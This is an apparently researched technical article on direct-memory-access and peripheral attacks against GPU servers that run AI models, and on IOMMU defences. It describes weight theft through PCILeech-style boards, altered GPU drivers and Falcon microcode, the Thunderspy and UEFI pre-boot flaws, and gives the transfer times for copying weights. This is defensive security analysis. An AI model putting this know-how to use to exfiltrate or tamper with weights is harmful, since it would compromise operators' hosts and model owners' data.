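# Direct-memory-access and peripheral attacks on servers that run AI models

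## What is direct memory access, and why does an AI server depend on it?

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write a computer's main memory without the processor copying the data. Almost every fast part of a modern server uses it, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models, the network cards, the storage drives, and often the small management chip that lets staff run the machine remotely. In a DMA attack, whoever controls a device uses this access to read memory that the operating system never offered to the device, or to overwrite the operating system's code and data. Passwords, file permissions and antivirus software do not check these transfers, because they all act through the processor, which takes no part in the copying.

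Researchers first showed such attacks on personal computers, through external ports such as FireWire and Thunderbolt. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks from plug-in devices, warns that a malicious or compromised device can potentially reach all of physical memory, even if the system's designers meant it to use only certain regions. A server that runs AI models has many devices with direct memory access, and it holds unusually valuable data. The most valuable are the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An attacker could copy the weights to run the model elsewhere, or alter them to change how it behaves.

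### One transfer from start to finish

Suppose a program requests a block of a file from a drive. The drive's driver, the part of the operating system that controls the device, sets aside a buffer in main memory. The program refers to the buffer by a virtual address, which is private to the program and which the processor translates into a physical address at every access. The drive cannot use the virtual address because its requests do not go through the processor's translation. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), a manual for driver writers, explains that the driver has the kernel, the core of the operating system, convert the virtual range into a list of physical pages and "pin" them, so that they are ready for the device and stay in place until the transfer ends.

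The driver then needs a device address (IOVA), which the drive will put in its requests. On simple machines, this is the physical address. On many others, hardware between the device and memory translates the device address into a physical one, as Miller, Henderson and Jelinek explain in *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*. The driver gives the drive the device address, the length and a command. A circuit in the drive called the DMA engine then sends write requests over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link that joins GPUs, network cards and drives to the processor and to each other. Each request carries an address and some data. Meanwhile, the processor runs other programs.

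After sending the last of the data, the drive sends an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop and attend to it. Older devices used a dedicated wire for this. According to Mares and Grundler's *How To Write Linux PCI Drivers*, newer ones can deliver the interrupt as one more memory write, to the processor's interrupt controller, and the hardware guarantees that the data is visible in memory by the time the interrupt arrives. The driver then unmaps the buffer, which withdraws the device address, and the program reads its data.

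Nothing in this sequence forces the device to use only the address that the driver supplies. A drive with altered firmware could put a different address in its next request. The operating system does have one switch, a "bus master" bit in the device's command register, but the bit lets the device start either all memory requests or none. A device can also keep using an old address after it has been unmapped, unless hardware prevents this.

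An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that translates the memory addresses devices use and blocks requests the operating system has not allowed. When it is on and set to restrict a device, that device should be able to reach only the memory the operating system has mapped for it. Intel calls its version VT-d, AMD calls its version AMD-Vi, and Arm calls its version SMMU.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

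Much AI work runs on servers with eight GPUs and two ordinary processors. A recent example is the DGX B300. NVIDIA lists its main parts as two Intel Xeon processors with 2 terabytes of system memory, eight B300 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, and eight ConnectX-8 network cards that link the server to the rest of the cluster. It also lists eight solid-state drives that serve as a cache, two drives to start the system from, and two BlueField-3 cards for the storage and management networks. The BlueField-3 is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor cores and operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists similar parts for the newer model, including eight Rubin GPUs, two Xeons and eight ConnectX-9 cards.

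The host (the main processors, their memory and their operating system) is only one part of the machine. The eight GPUs of a DGX B300 together have 2.3 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the host has by default.

PCIe connects these parts in trees. Each tree has a processor at its root and, below it, switches that forward packets among the devices. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025) describes the older DGX A100, in which each of the two processors has two trees. Every tree has a level of switches, with two GPUs, up to two drives and two slots for network or storage cards, so a GPU sits very close to a particular network card. For the DGX B200, NVIDIA publishes a table that pairs each of the eight cluster network cards with one GPU. In the B300, the network cards sit in the same tray as the GPUs and connect to them directly over PCIe. The GPUs also connect to each other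 through NVLink, which does not use PCIe.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on the motherboard, used to run the server remotely. It has its own network port and offers remote control of the screen, keyboard and storage. In the DGX B300, it keeps working even when too few power supplies remain for the server itself to start.

Most of these parts can start memory requests. GPUs, network cards, DPUs, drives and storage controllers all contain DMA engines, which they need to work at full speed. The switches mainly forward requests from other parts. Whether a BMC can start requests to the host's memory depends on its chip. Jeffery (2020), in *soc*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, quotes a description of two widely used ASPEED management chips, the AST2500 and AST2600, which have an engine for DMA between the BMC and the host. Neuschäfer (2022),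 answering a developer's question in *Read CPU memory from BMC*, wrote that the hardware has to support such access and that HP's iLO controllers do. To know whether a server's BMC can read the host's memory, a buyer has to find out which chip it uses and how the maker has wired and configured it.

Some servers use a different layout. In NVIDIA's rack-scale machines, a chip-to-chip version of NVLink connects the Grace processors, according to the company's *System Hardware & Components*. The network cards and drives are still separate devices with DMA engines.

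Servers use direct access because it is faster. If every byte moving between a drive or network card and a GPU has to pass through the host, the host's own connections become a bottleneck. NVIDIA describes servers whose processors can handle at most 25 gigabytes a second per PCIe tree, while the GPUs and network cards in that tree can handle 50. A direct path through the switch restores the full rate. The need for such paths has since grown as network cards have become faster. One of the B300's cluster network cards runs at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, which would move a terabyte of weights in about ten seconds. Large models also run across many GPUs that continually exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* describes NCCL, the company's library for this traffic, as relying heavily on direct transfers between GPUs and from GPUs to network cards. An operator could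 in principle forbid these transfers, but few would accept the loss of performance.

### How devices expose their own memory

Devices have their own memory and control registers, which other parts of the server need to access. PCIe allows this through address windows. Each device has up to six base address registers (BARs), and each BAR defines a range of addresses that belongs to the device. A window with 64-bit addresses uses two of the six. People use "BAR" to mean both the register and the window.

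When the server starts, the kernel reads each BAR and converts the address in it to a physical address that the processor can use. After that, a processor write to an address in the window sends a packet to the device instead of changing main memory. The driver in the example above passed its command to the drive this way. A BMC can also share memory with the host this way. In *soc* (2026), a later exchange on the kernel mailing list, Layet explains that one window of an ASPEED chip exposes a region of the BMC's own memory.

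Other devices can use the same windows. According to NVIDIA, a device reads and writes another device's BAR addresses in the same way as system memory. This is called a peer-to-peer transfer, and it does not pass through host memory. It may also bypass the processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support* explains that when both devices sit below PCIe switches, a transfer can stay among the switches and never reach the root of the tree. Whether it does depends on Access Control Services (ACS), a PCIe feature that can force peer-to-peer traffic up to the processor. The IOMMU is located there too, so a transfer that stays among the switches bypasses it.

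On NVIDIA's GPUs, the window that matters most is BAR1, through which other devices can reach the GPU's main memory. The smallest BAR1 window on the old Kepler generation was 256 megabytes, while some data-centre GPUs have windows of 16 gigabytes or more. A small window gives limited protection because it can show any part of the GPU's memory, and software moves large amounts of data through it in pieces. NVIDIA's driver normally requires a program to own GPU memory before opening it to another device. But the driver checks ownership in software when it creates the mapping, so a rogue device that sends packets directly to the window bypasses the check.

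### From disk to GPU

A model's weights begin as files on a drive in the server or on a storage system elsewhere in the data centre. On the usual path, the DMA engine of the drive or network card writes them into a part of host memory called a bounce buffer. NVIDIA describes the data as coming in through a PCIe switch, passing through the processor to system memory, and then going back down to the GPU. The last step requires a second copy, and the GPU's own DMA engine usually makes it by copying the buffer's contents into GPU memory.

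NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage lets model weights reach the GPU without passing through host memory. Drives generally don't expose their memory for other devices to read, so the GPU can't fetch the weights from the drive. Instead, the drive or network card writes them directly into GPU memory through BAR1, after the host sets up the transfer. An attacker who can read only host memory can't capture the weights during these transfers, but the drives and network cards now have a working route into the memory where the weights end up.

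Encryption protects little of this journey on an ordinary server. The DGX B300's eight cache drives are self-encrypting, so each drive's controller encrypts data when storing it and decrypts it when reading it. A thief who removes a drive can't read its data without the key, but while the server is running, the drives are unlocked and send out data unencrypted. If the operator encrypts the files in software instead, they cross PCIe encrypted and the processor decrypts them, leaving a readable copy in host memory. Software encryption works poorly with the direct path, since NVIDIA advises that GPUDirect Storage does not help when the processor has to work on the data before the GPU does. With either method, the data must be decrypted before the GPU can calculate with it.

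The weights may also stay in host memory long after they have been copied to the GPUs, because Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory in case a program needs them again. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits in the host memory of a single DGX B300, and in its GPU memory with space left over. When operators spread a model over several servers, each GPU holds only a share of the weights, and an attacker who controls one device may get no more than that share.

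Several other things on the server are worth stealing or changing:

- **Encryption keys and passwords.** The host needs keys to decrypt files and network traffic, and credentials to log in to storage and other services. These are tiny, and one of them may open far more than this server.
- **User prompts and the model's answers.** They usually cross the internet in encrypted form. The service has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it.
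- **Cached attention data.** While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier piece of text so that it need not compute them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, though its "keys" have nothing to do with encryption. The model computes it from the conversation, so it carries the conversation's content.
- **GPU program code.** The driver loads the programs that carry out the model's arithmetic into GPU memory. Someone who can change them can change the model's output and leave the weights untouched.

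The table shows where each kind of data can be read on a server without confidential computing, which is a set of hardware protections that encrypt memory to protect it from the server's own operator.

| Data | On the drive or the network | In host memory | In GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Encrypted only if the operator chooses | In the clear after any decryption; absent on the direct path | In the clear |
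| Keys and passwords | Often under another key | In the clear while in use | Normally absent |
| Prompts and answers | Usually encrypted on the internet; inside the data centre it varies | In the clear | In the clear, as numbers that stand for pieces of text |
| Cached attention data | Normally absent, unless the operator moves it there to save space | The same | In the clear |
| GPU program code | Encrypted only if the operator chooses | In the clear while the driver loads it | In the clear |

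Host memory therefore gives an attacker the widest choice of targets, including the keys. GPU memory is the only place where the weights must stay readable for as long as the model runs.

### Five kinds of attacker

How much any defence is worth depends on who the attacker is and where that person starts.

Someone with physical access can plug in a device built for the attack, or swap a genuine part for a doctored one. Ready-made cards for reading a computer's memory over PCIe are on sale, and Dumitru and colleagues used one in their experiments. Data centres have guards and locks, but technicians still need to handle the machines, and makers design servers for quick repair. In the DGX B300, for example, the motherboard and GPU trays slide out on rails, and the BMC sits on a replaceable module. The attacker needs no password or software flaw to get started, but risks being caught and has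 to visit every machine.

A supplier who ships an altered part gets the same access without entering the building. The part could be a network card, a drive or a whole motherboard, and the maker, a subcontractor or someone handling it in transit could alter it. The customer's staff then install it in the right slot, with the expected label. One bad batch can reach many servers, but the attacker has less control over where the parts go and still needs a way to get stolen data out.

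An attacker can take control of a device's firmware, the software stored on the device itself, remotely. They might exploit a flaw in a device such as a network card or BMC, or gain administrator rights on the host for long enough to install altered firmware. Because the hardware is genuine, the change isn't visible on inspection, and it may survive reinstalling the operating system. The device also keeps the memory access that the operating system granted it for its normal work.

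A cloud customer who rents a GPU by the hour and may only run programs on it starts with the least access, and cannot touch the hardware, the driver or the firmware. The GPU page table, which is stored in GPU memory, determines which physical memory on the GPU or the host the customer's programs can reach. GPUHammer, an earlier study that Dumitru and colleagues cite, corrupted bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 with ordinary user-level GPU code, so this limit deserves less confidence than it once had. Renting a GPU is cheap and legal, so these customers are the largest group of potential attackers. A customer who finds the right flaw can take over the driver or the device.

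The last attacker is a malicious server operator. Against the other four, the defender protects the host and trusts its operating system to control what devices and customers may do. But an AI company may keep its weights and process its users' prompts in a data centre that belongs to someone else, and then neither the company nor its users can simply trust the host. The operator, or an employee with the right access, can read the host's memory directly, load a modified driver or add a device. An IOMMU doesn't protect against this attacker, because the operator controls the operating system that sets its rules.

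Protection against a server's operator has to come from the chips. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and shields it from the operator. Attestation is a signed report that proves to a remote party what the hardware is and what firmware and software it runs. The owner of the model weights can require a good report before releasing the key that decrypts them, but still has to trust the companies that design the processor and the GPU. Those defending the host treat the GPU as one more device to restrict, but the owner of the weights has to include it in the protected boundary because it cannot run the model without reading them.

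## What can a malicious device do when nothing checks its memory requests?

If a server's IOMMU is missing, switched off or in passthrough mode (which uses each device's addresses unchanged), the address in a device's request is a physical address. The device can read or write memory at any of these addresses. *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of attacks that begin in GPU programs, confirms that a GPU can reach all of the host's memory without an IOMMU.

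### Finding the data

Physical memory has no labels showing which file or program a page belongs to. The pages of one file or program may be scattered across the whole range, and a device receives only their raw contents, so most attacks start with reading. In *FireWire all your memory are belong to us*, Becher, Dornseif and Klein (2005) listed what an attacker can get by reading alone: the picture on the screen, any text that a search turns up, and possible encryption keys. With more work, the attacker can reconstruct how the operating system has arranged its memory. The tables that the processor uses to translate virtual addresses are also in memory, so a device that reads them can work out which pages belong to which program.

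In 2005, the three researchers noted that few people had experience with this reconstruction. Free software now does much of it. *PCILeech and MemProcFS* (Frisk, 2022) presented a tool that shows a computer's memory as files that the user can click to open.

To take control of the machine, an attacker looks for the kernel, which Linux has placed at a random physical location since version 4.8. Firmware Security's *Attacking UEFI Runtime Services* (2017) explains that on a computer with plenty of memory, this location is probably above the first 4 gigabytes, which was as far as some attack hardware could reach. Ulf Frisk, the security researcher who wrote the free DMA attack tool PCILeech, got around this limit by attacking a part of the start-up firmware that stays in memory while Linux runs, then using it to take over the kernel. Newer attack boards can reach all of memory, so the random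 location now does little more than lengthen the attacker's search.

### Changing the data

With write access, Becher and colleagues could change which user a process belongs to, insert code into a running process, or add a new process. The processor's page permissions do not restrict devices, so a device can overwrite code that is read-only to programs on the host.

An attacker only needs to write a small piece of code into the kernel this way, and that code can carry out the rest of the attack with full privileges. According to the *PCILeech* project page, which Frisk maintains under the account name ufrisk, the tool can insert code into the Windows, Linux and FreeBSD kernels. It can then open the target's files as if they were on an attached drive, or remove the need for a login password.

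On an AI server, the attacker could copy the weights from host memory, or take the credentials for the storage system that holds them. The attacker could also use the device to alter the copy of a weights file that Linux has cached in host memory, and the server would load the altered model the next time it read from the cache. The file on the drive would stay intact, and a restart would clear the altered copy.

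None of this requires a new program or driver on the host, so security software has no suspicious process to find. A scanner may still notice changed kernel code, and reading invalid addresses may freeze the target, according to Frisk's project page. An operator could easily mistake such a freeze for a hardware fault.

### From FireWire ports to cheating at games

FireWire, which Apple developed, linked computers to cameras, disks and music players. The standard for FireWire controllers had them handle requests for physical memory without involving the operating system. In October 2004, PacSec's *Firewire/IEEE 1394 Considered Harmful to Physical Security* warned that a malicious device could use this to read and modify a computer's memory. The advisory announced Maximillian Dornseif's talk "Owned by an iPod".

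In the tests that Becher and colleagues reported, FreeBSD let the device read and write memory, Linux let it only write, and Windows XP allowed neither. Mac OS at first allowed both, but version 10.3.9 allowed neither. The controllers could filter requests by sender, but the Linux driver accepted them from every device. Its developers had left filtering for later, according to a comment in the code. By 2006, Windows XP had turned out to be open too, as long as the attacking device identified itself as a type that Windows allowed to use DMA.

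Thunderbolt extended PCIe to an external port. Intel's main defence was to ask the user to approve each new device. Ruytenberg (2020) showed how to defeat this defence in *Breaking Thunderbolt Protocol Security*. The Thunderbolt controller checked the signature on its firmware during an update but not when the computer started, so an attacker who wrote directly to the controller's storage chip could run altered firmware. The attacker could then give a malicious device the identity of an approved one, or switch off the approval system while the settings screen still showed it as on.

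Ruytenberg named the attacks Thunderspy. They use seven flaws in nine scenarios, and an attacker needs a screwdriver, some portable equipment and about five minutes alone with the computer. They affected every computer with Thunderbolt shipped between 2011 and 2020, though some models from 2019 onwards were only partly vulnerable because they had Kernel DMA Protection, which uses the IOMMU to restrict Thunderbolt devices to certain memory. Intel replied in *More Information on Thunderbolt™ Security Research Published by Eindhoven University* (2020) that the demonstrations used systems without this protection. Ruytenberg agrees that it stops the memory attacks, although a malicious device can still do harm in other ways, such as by posing as a keyboard. Checking a device's identity failed because the attacker could copy it, whereas the IOMMU limits what a device can reach regardless of its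 identity.

Frisk made these attacks cheap. In the abstract of his 2016 talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, *Direct Memory Attack the Kernel*, he promised complete control of operating system kernels with $100 of hardware, and he released PCILeech afterwards. *Taking DMA Attacks To The Next Level* (Trikalinou and Lake, 2017) recounts how he also obtained the disk encryption password of a MacBook Air, through a flaw that Apple fixed in December 2016.

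The first PCILeech hardware could read only 4 gigabytes of memory unless the user first inserted code into the kernel. Frisk then moved to boards with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can redefine. These boards can reach all of memory and send any PCIe packet the user chooses. In the slides for his Chaos Communication Congress (34C3) talk, *Public FPGA based DMA Attacking*, Frisk noted that the attacker still needs physical access, and that computers often have an IOMMU but may not use it. PCILeech does not work when the operating system uses the IOMMU.

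People who cheat at computer games became major buyers of such boards. Riot Games, which makes the shooting game Valorant, says DMA devices have been the most effective and expensive way to cheat for years. Tom's Hardware's *Valorant anti-cheat update soft-bricks $6,000 cheating hardware* describes the usual setup. A card in the gaming computer reads the game's memory and sends the data over USB to a second computer, which runs the cheating software. Another device sends the second computer's commands back as ordinary mouse and keyboard input. Riot's anti-cheat software monitors only the first computer.

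The sellers disguise these cards with firmware that makes the operating system treat them as network adapters, USB cards or storage controllers. Riot later blocked many of the cards. It has not explained how, but Tom's Hardware reports a widespread theory that its software now requires stricter IOMMU checks. This market matters to data centres because it pays for the development of cards that pass as ordinary hardware. A rogue card in a server would need the same disguise to match the operator's inventory.

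### Turning an NVIDIA GPU against its host

An attacker may not need to add a device. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates two attacks that use an NVIDIA GPU already in the computer. For both, the attacker must briefly be able to load a kernel module, which is code that runs as part of the operating system. A flaw in Linux might make this possible. Afterwards, the attacker needs only an ordinary user account.

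An attacker who can load a kernel module already controls the host, and can use the GPU to keep and hide that control. Security tools check the host's memory and running programs for changes, but they generally cannot inspect the GPU page table.

The first attack changes the GPU driver. Normally, a program can ask the driver to let the GPU use some of the program's own host memory. The driver checks the request and adds the memory to the GPU page table. After that, the processor does not check the GPU's reads and writes.

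The malicious module finds the driver in memory, overwrites part of its code and then unloads itself. The altered driver works normally until a program makes a particular series of invalid requests. It then skips its checks and gives that program's GPU code access to any page of host memory. The researchers wrote two GPU programs that used this access. One raised a process's privileges, and the other changed a process's code in read-only memory.

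The researchers found the right place in the driver fairly easily, because NVIDIA distributed that part as source code. The altered driver stays in host memory, where a tool that checks the kernel's code might find it, but an attacker who needs no further access can restore the original code.

The second attack leaves even less evidence. NVIDIA's GPUs contain small processors, called Falcons, for jobs such as managing power and switching between programs. The driver loads their software, or microcode, whenever it starts the GPU. On a Tesla C2075, Zhu and colleagues altered the microcode of a Falcon that could read and write host memory directly. They added about 4 kilobytes of code and ran it in short bursts so that it did not noticeably slow the graphics.

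The altered microcode regularly checked a few places in GPU memory for a secret signal. An ordinary user sent the signal by running a GPU program that filled 3 gigabytes with copies of it, and the microcode detected it in all ten trials. The microcode then gave administrator rights to a command-line process chosen in advance. The researchers found no trace of the malicious code in host memory or GPU memory. They carried out the full attack only with nouveau, an open-source driver. They showed only that they could insert simple code into NVIDIA's own microcode.

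Several defences would have stopped these attacks:

- **Control over kernel modules.** Neither attack can start if the attacker cannot load a module.
- **A restrictive IOMMU.** Both attacks worked when the IOMMU was off or in passthrough mode. At the time, several major versions of Linux left Intel's IOMMU off by default. When it was on, Linux's default setting blocked the attacks by frequently clearing all the translations that the IOMMU had stored. An attacker in the kernel could switch to another setting, in which an old translation might keep working for hours.
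- **Signed microcode.** From its Maxwell generation onwards, NVIDIA required signatures on Falcon microcode. Unsigned code can still run with fewer abilities, and on the later Pascal generation, most Falcons do not let it access physical memory. The researchers expected this to make the microcode attack much harder or impossible.

The C2075 belongs to the Fermi generation, which came before Maxwell, so the microcode attack is weak evidence about the GPUs in current AI servers. The driver attack depends less on the GPU's age and could work wherever an attacker can change the driver and the IOMMU does not restrict the GPU.

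### The gap before the operating system starts

An operating system cannot restrict devices until it is running. Before that, the server runs its start-up firmware, usually UEFI, which prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. A malicious device can plant code in memory during this time. Even if the operating system then switches on the IOMMU, the planted code remains and can interfere with whatever loads next. Many motherboards therefore offer "pre-boot DMA protection", in which the firmware sets up the IOMMU itself.

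This gap matters for servers because technicians usually turn a machine off to install a PCIe card, so the new card is present from the moment the machine next starts.

*Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025) describes boards whose firmware indicated that DMA protection was on although it had not set up the IOMMU correctly. An operator who checked the settings would have seen nothing wrong. The center, a US group that coordinates the handling of security flaws, published the note as VU#382314 on December 17, 2025. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games found the flaw while working to stop cheating.

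Four makers confirmed that the flaw affected their boards, and each has its own number in the CVE catalogue of security flaws:

| Maker | CVE number | Affected boards |
|---|---|---|
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | Thirteen Intel chipsets, from the Z490 to the W790 |
| Gigabyte | CVE-2025-14302 | Updates cover boards with Intel 600, 700 and 800 series, AMD 600 and 800 series, and TRX50 chipsets |
| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | CERT/CC's note gives no list |
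| ASRock | CVE-2025-14304 | Intel 500, 600, 700 and 800 series chipsets |

The fix is a firmware update, but owners may also need to change a setting. ASUS tells them to set the IOMMU protection option to "Enable with Full Protection", and ASRock tells them to check the pre-boot protection setting after updating. When ASRock published its advice, it had released updates for its 600, 700 and 800 series boards and was still working on the 500 series. According to PC Gamer, the weaker protection made boards compatible with more PCIe devices, some of which have trouble with DMA protection during start-up. An operator should therefore test the server's cards after turning on full protection.

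The flaw did affect some server boards. *ASRock, ASRockRack, ASRockInd|Motherboard*, a notice from Taiwan's computer emergency team (TWCERT/CC), includes products from ASRock Rack, ASRock's server-board subsidiary. The ASUS and Gigabyte lists also include the W790 and TRX50 chipsets, which are made for workstations that can run AI models on a few GPUs.

It is less clear whether the flaw affected the large eight-GPU servers. Supermicro, a major maker of them, said its firmware was not affected. When CERT/CC last revised its note on December 22, 2025, it listed Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo as "unknown", and NVIDIA was not among the 24 entries. CERT/CC cautions that its notes mainly identify affected companies, not particular products, so buyers of these servers need to ask the maker about the exact model and firmware version.

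### How long it takes to copy a model

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. A PCIe 5.0 x16 connection, which has sixteen lanes and carries about 63 gigabytes a second in each direction, could transfer them in 2.2 seconds. A single lane of the older PCIe 3.0 would take about 2.4 minutes.

The boards that attackers can buy are usually slower. Frisk's project page lists speeds for several, including ZDMA, which Dumitru and colleagues used in their experiments. The table also shows times for a one-terabyte model.

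| Route | Speed | 140 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 x16, at link speed | 63 GB/s | 2.2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| ZDMA board, over Thunderbolt 3 | 1,000 MB/s | 2.3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| PCIe 3.0 x1, at link speed | 985 MB/s | 2.4 minutes | 17 minutes |
| GBOX board, over OCuLink | 400 MB/s | 5.8 minutes | 42 minutes |
| LeetDMA board, over USB-C | 190 MB/s | 12 minutes | 1.5 hours |
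| HP management chip with altered firmware | 1 MB/s | 39 hours | 12 days |

These times are all lower bounds, because other traffic shares the connections and the attacker first has to find the weights. The attacker could instead copy all 2 terabytes of a DGX B300's host memory and search the copy later, which would take about three hours with a board that copies 190 megabytes a second. The weights may not be in host memory at all if the server loaded them directly into the GPUs.

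The attacker must then get the data out of the building. A capture board normally sends it over a cable to a second computer, which someone has to place near the server and later collect. *PicoDMA* (Sandin, 2019) presents a small DMA implant with its own radio, which removes the need for the cable. An attacker might also use the server's network connection. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier project by Arrigo Triulzi in which a GPU ran a remote login service and received its packets directly from a network card, bypassing the host.

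The server's connection to the outside world may be much slower than its internal links. Sending 140 gigabytes takes 3.1 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, it takes 31 hours, which gives staff more time to notice. Such limits do little to protect a 32-byte encryption key, which may unlock a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

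## How does an IOMMU restrict devices, and what does it cost?

An IOMMU limits devices' access to memory much as the processor limits that of ordinary programs. Chip makers first built IOMMUs for virtualization, so that a server could give each virtual machine its own devices. Apple's macOS 10.8.2, released in 2012, was the first system to turn the IOMMU on by default to protect against malicious devices (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, *Thunderclap*, 2019).

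A server usually has several IOMMUs. The Xeon servers that Tiemann, Weissman and colleagues (2023) used in *IOTLB-SC* had four per processor, one at the root of each PCIe tree. According to the Linux guide *x86 IOMMU Support*, the server's firmware gives the operating system a list of the IOMMUs and the devices each one controls.

### One request, step by step

Every PCIe memory request carries a 16-bit number that identifies the device sending it. For each device, the operating system keeps a table that maps pages of device addresses, normally 4,096 bytes (4 KiB) each, to pages of physical memory. Each entry also sets whether the device may read the page, write to it or both.

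Suppose a server has a network card and a drive. The card's driver has set aside physical page 900 for an incoming packet. The operating system adds an entry to the card's table that maps device page 5 to physical page 900 with write-only access. The drive's table has no entry for page 5.

1. The card sends a write request with the device address 20,580, which is byte 100 of page 5 (5 × 4,096 + 100).
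2. The IOMMU reads the card's identifier and selects the card's table.
3. It finds the entry for page 5, which points to physical page 900, and checks that the entry allows writing.
4. It replaces the address with 3,686,500 (900 × 4,096 + 100) and forwards the request to memory.
5. The drive, which is running altered firmware, now sends a read request with the same device address. The IOMMU selects the drive's table, finds no entry for page 5, blocks the request and notifies the operating system, which can log it.

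The drive would also fail if it sent 3,686,500, the real physical address. The IOMMU would treat this as another device address and look it up in the drive's table, which has no entry for page 900 either. Once the packet has arrived, the card's driver has the operating system remove the card's entry, and the card loses its access too.

An IOMMU checks where a device reads and writes, but not what it writes. A malicious drive can therefore write altered weights to a page it has permission to use. *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016) proposes a safer way to use IOMMUs, but its design doesn't cover such attacks. An IOMMU also grants permission for whole pages. A 1,500-byte network packet fills less than half a page, and the kernel may keep unrelated data in the rest, where the network card can access it.

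Interrupts need a separate check because devices can raise them with memory writes, so a rogue device could try to forge one. With interrupt remapping, the IOMMU looks up each interrupt in another table and delivers only those that the operating system has set up for that device. Markuze and colleagues describe this as an effective defence with little overhead. Linux has its own build option for interrupt remapping, so an operator should check it separately from address translation.

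### Domains, groups and ACS

*IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, by Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, defines a domain as a set of address mappings and permissions that one or more devices use, and notes that most devices get their own domain. Devices that share a domain can reach the same memory. For example, Windows puts linked GPUs into a single domain, according to Microsoft's *IOMMU DMA remapping*.

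An operator can choose how to assign domains, but the hardware determines the groups. A group is the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from all others. Two devices share a group if one might reach the other without going through the IOMMU. This can happen when a PCIe switch forwards traffic directly between them, or when devices on one card are connected internally. Devices behind a bridge to the older PCI standard also share a group, because their requests all appear to come from the bridge.

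IOMMU groups matter most when an operator gives a device to a virtual machine. The Linux kernel's *VFIO* documentation explains that a group can have only one owner. To give a virtual machine one GPU, the operator must therefore also give it the other devices in the GPU's group or disconnect them from their host drivers.

Access Control Services (ACS) close the direct route by sending these requests up to the IOMMU, but only if every part of the path supports the feature. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* explains that if one part does not, the operating system must assume that the devices below it can reach each other, so it puts them in one group. The longer route slows traffic between GPUs and network cards, so some vendors advise operators to turn ACS off.

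### Stored translations and ATS

The operating system arranges each device's table as a tree. To translate a 48-bit address, the IOMMU reads four entries, one at each level. Doing this for every request would be slow, so the IOMMU stores recent translations in a small cache called the IOTLB. All the devices it controls share this cache.

Manufacturers publish little about this cache. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking*, a study of fast network cards, cites estimates that the cache holds 64 entries on some Intel processors and that each miss takes about 330 nanoseconds. Those 64 entries cover 256 KiB of memory with ordinary 4 KiB pages, or 128 MiB with the 2 MiB pages that many IOMMUs also support. However, each 2 MiB entry lets the device access a much larger area of memory.

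The cache also creates a security problem. When the operating system removes an entry from a device's table, a cached copy keeps working until the IOMMU deletes it. This deletion, called invalidation, is slow. Rajapaksha and colleagues measured an average of 2,548 processor cycles on an Intel Xeon Silver 4314 and 6,968 on an AMD EPYC 7402P, or about 1.1 and 2.5 microseconds. A busy network card may need millions of mappings a second.

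Address Translation Services (ATS) let devices keep translations in their own caches, which reduces delays and the load on the shared cache. The device asks the IOMMU for a translation, stores the answer and marks its later requests as already translated. The IOMMU does not translate these requests again, so a malicious device may be able to abuse the marking. ATS also does not always improve speed. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall* reports that, according to NVIDIA's support staff, ATS could store only translations for 1 GiB pages on Intel processors since the Ice Lake generation.

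### Four operating modes

Whether an IOMMU protects the host depends on its mode. Linux has two modes that translate addresses, "lazy" and "strict", which differ in how soon the system deletes old translations from the cache.

| Mode | What happens to a request | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Off | It goes to the physical address that the device supplies | Nothing |
| Passthrough | The IOMMU is on but leaves the address unchanged | Nothing against the host's own devices; a device given to a virtual machine can still reach only that machine's memory |
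| Lazy | The IOMMU translates the address; Linux clears old translations in batches, after 256 removals or 10 milliseconds | All memory except the pages mapped for the device and those it has recently lost |
| Strict | The IOMMU translates the address; the system clears each old translation as soon as it removes the mapping | All memory except the pages currently mapped for the device |

During the short delay in lazy mode, a malicious device may be able to read or change memory that has since been reused. Lazy mode still prevents most of what a device could do in passthrough mode.

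An IOMMU that the server reports as enabled may be in passthrough mode. Intel (2024), in its Linux tuning guide for the Ethernet 700 series of network cards, recommends this mode for the best host network performance when VT-d is enabled in the firmware. The network card can then still read the host's keys, even though the IOMMU is working. Operators leave the IOMMU on for virtualization. A virtual machine's mappings rarely change, so confining a GPU or network card to that machine's memory adds little overhead. This protects the host and the other virtual machines, but devices assigned to a customer's virtual machine can normally still access that machine's memory.

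Linux's default build settings select lazy mode on x86 processors, which include Intel's Xeons and AMD's EPYCs, and on IBM mainframes. They select strict mode on other processors. NVIDIA's Grace processors use Arm cores, so a standard kernel runs them in strict mode. Whoever builds the kernel can choose another mode, including passthrough, and an operator can override that choice when starting the server.

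These settings apply only if the IOMMU is on. According to an answer in the privacy forum thread *How to properly enable IOMMU on Linux?*, Linux turns on AMD's IOMMU automatically, but Intel's needs a start-up option. Distributors can build kernels that turn on Intel's without it, so whether an Intel server needs the option depends on its distribution.

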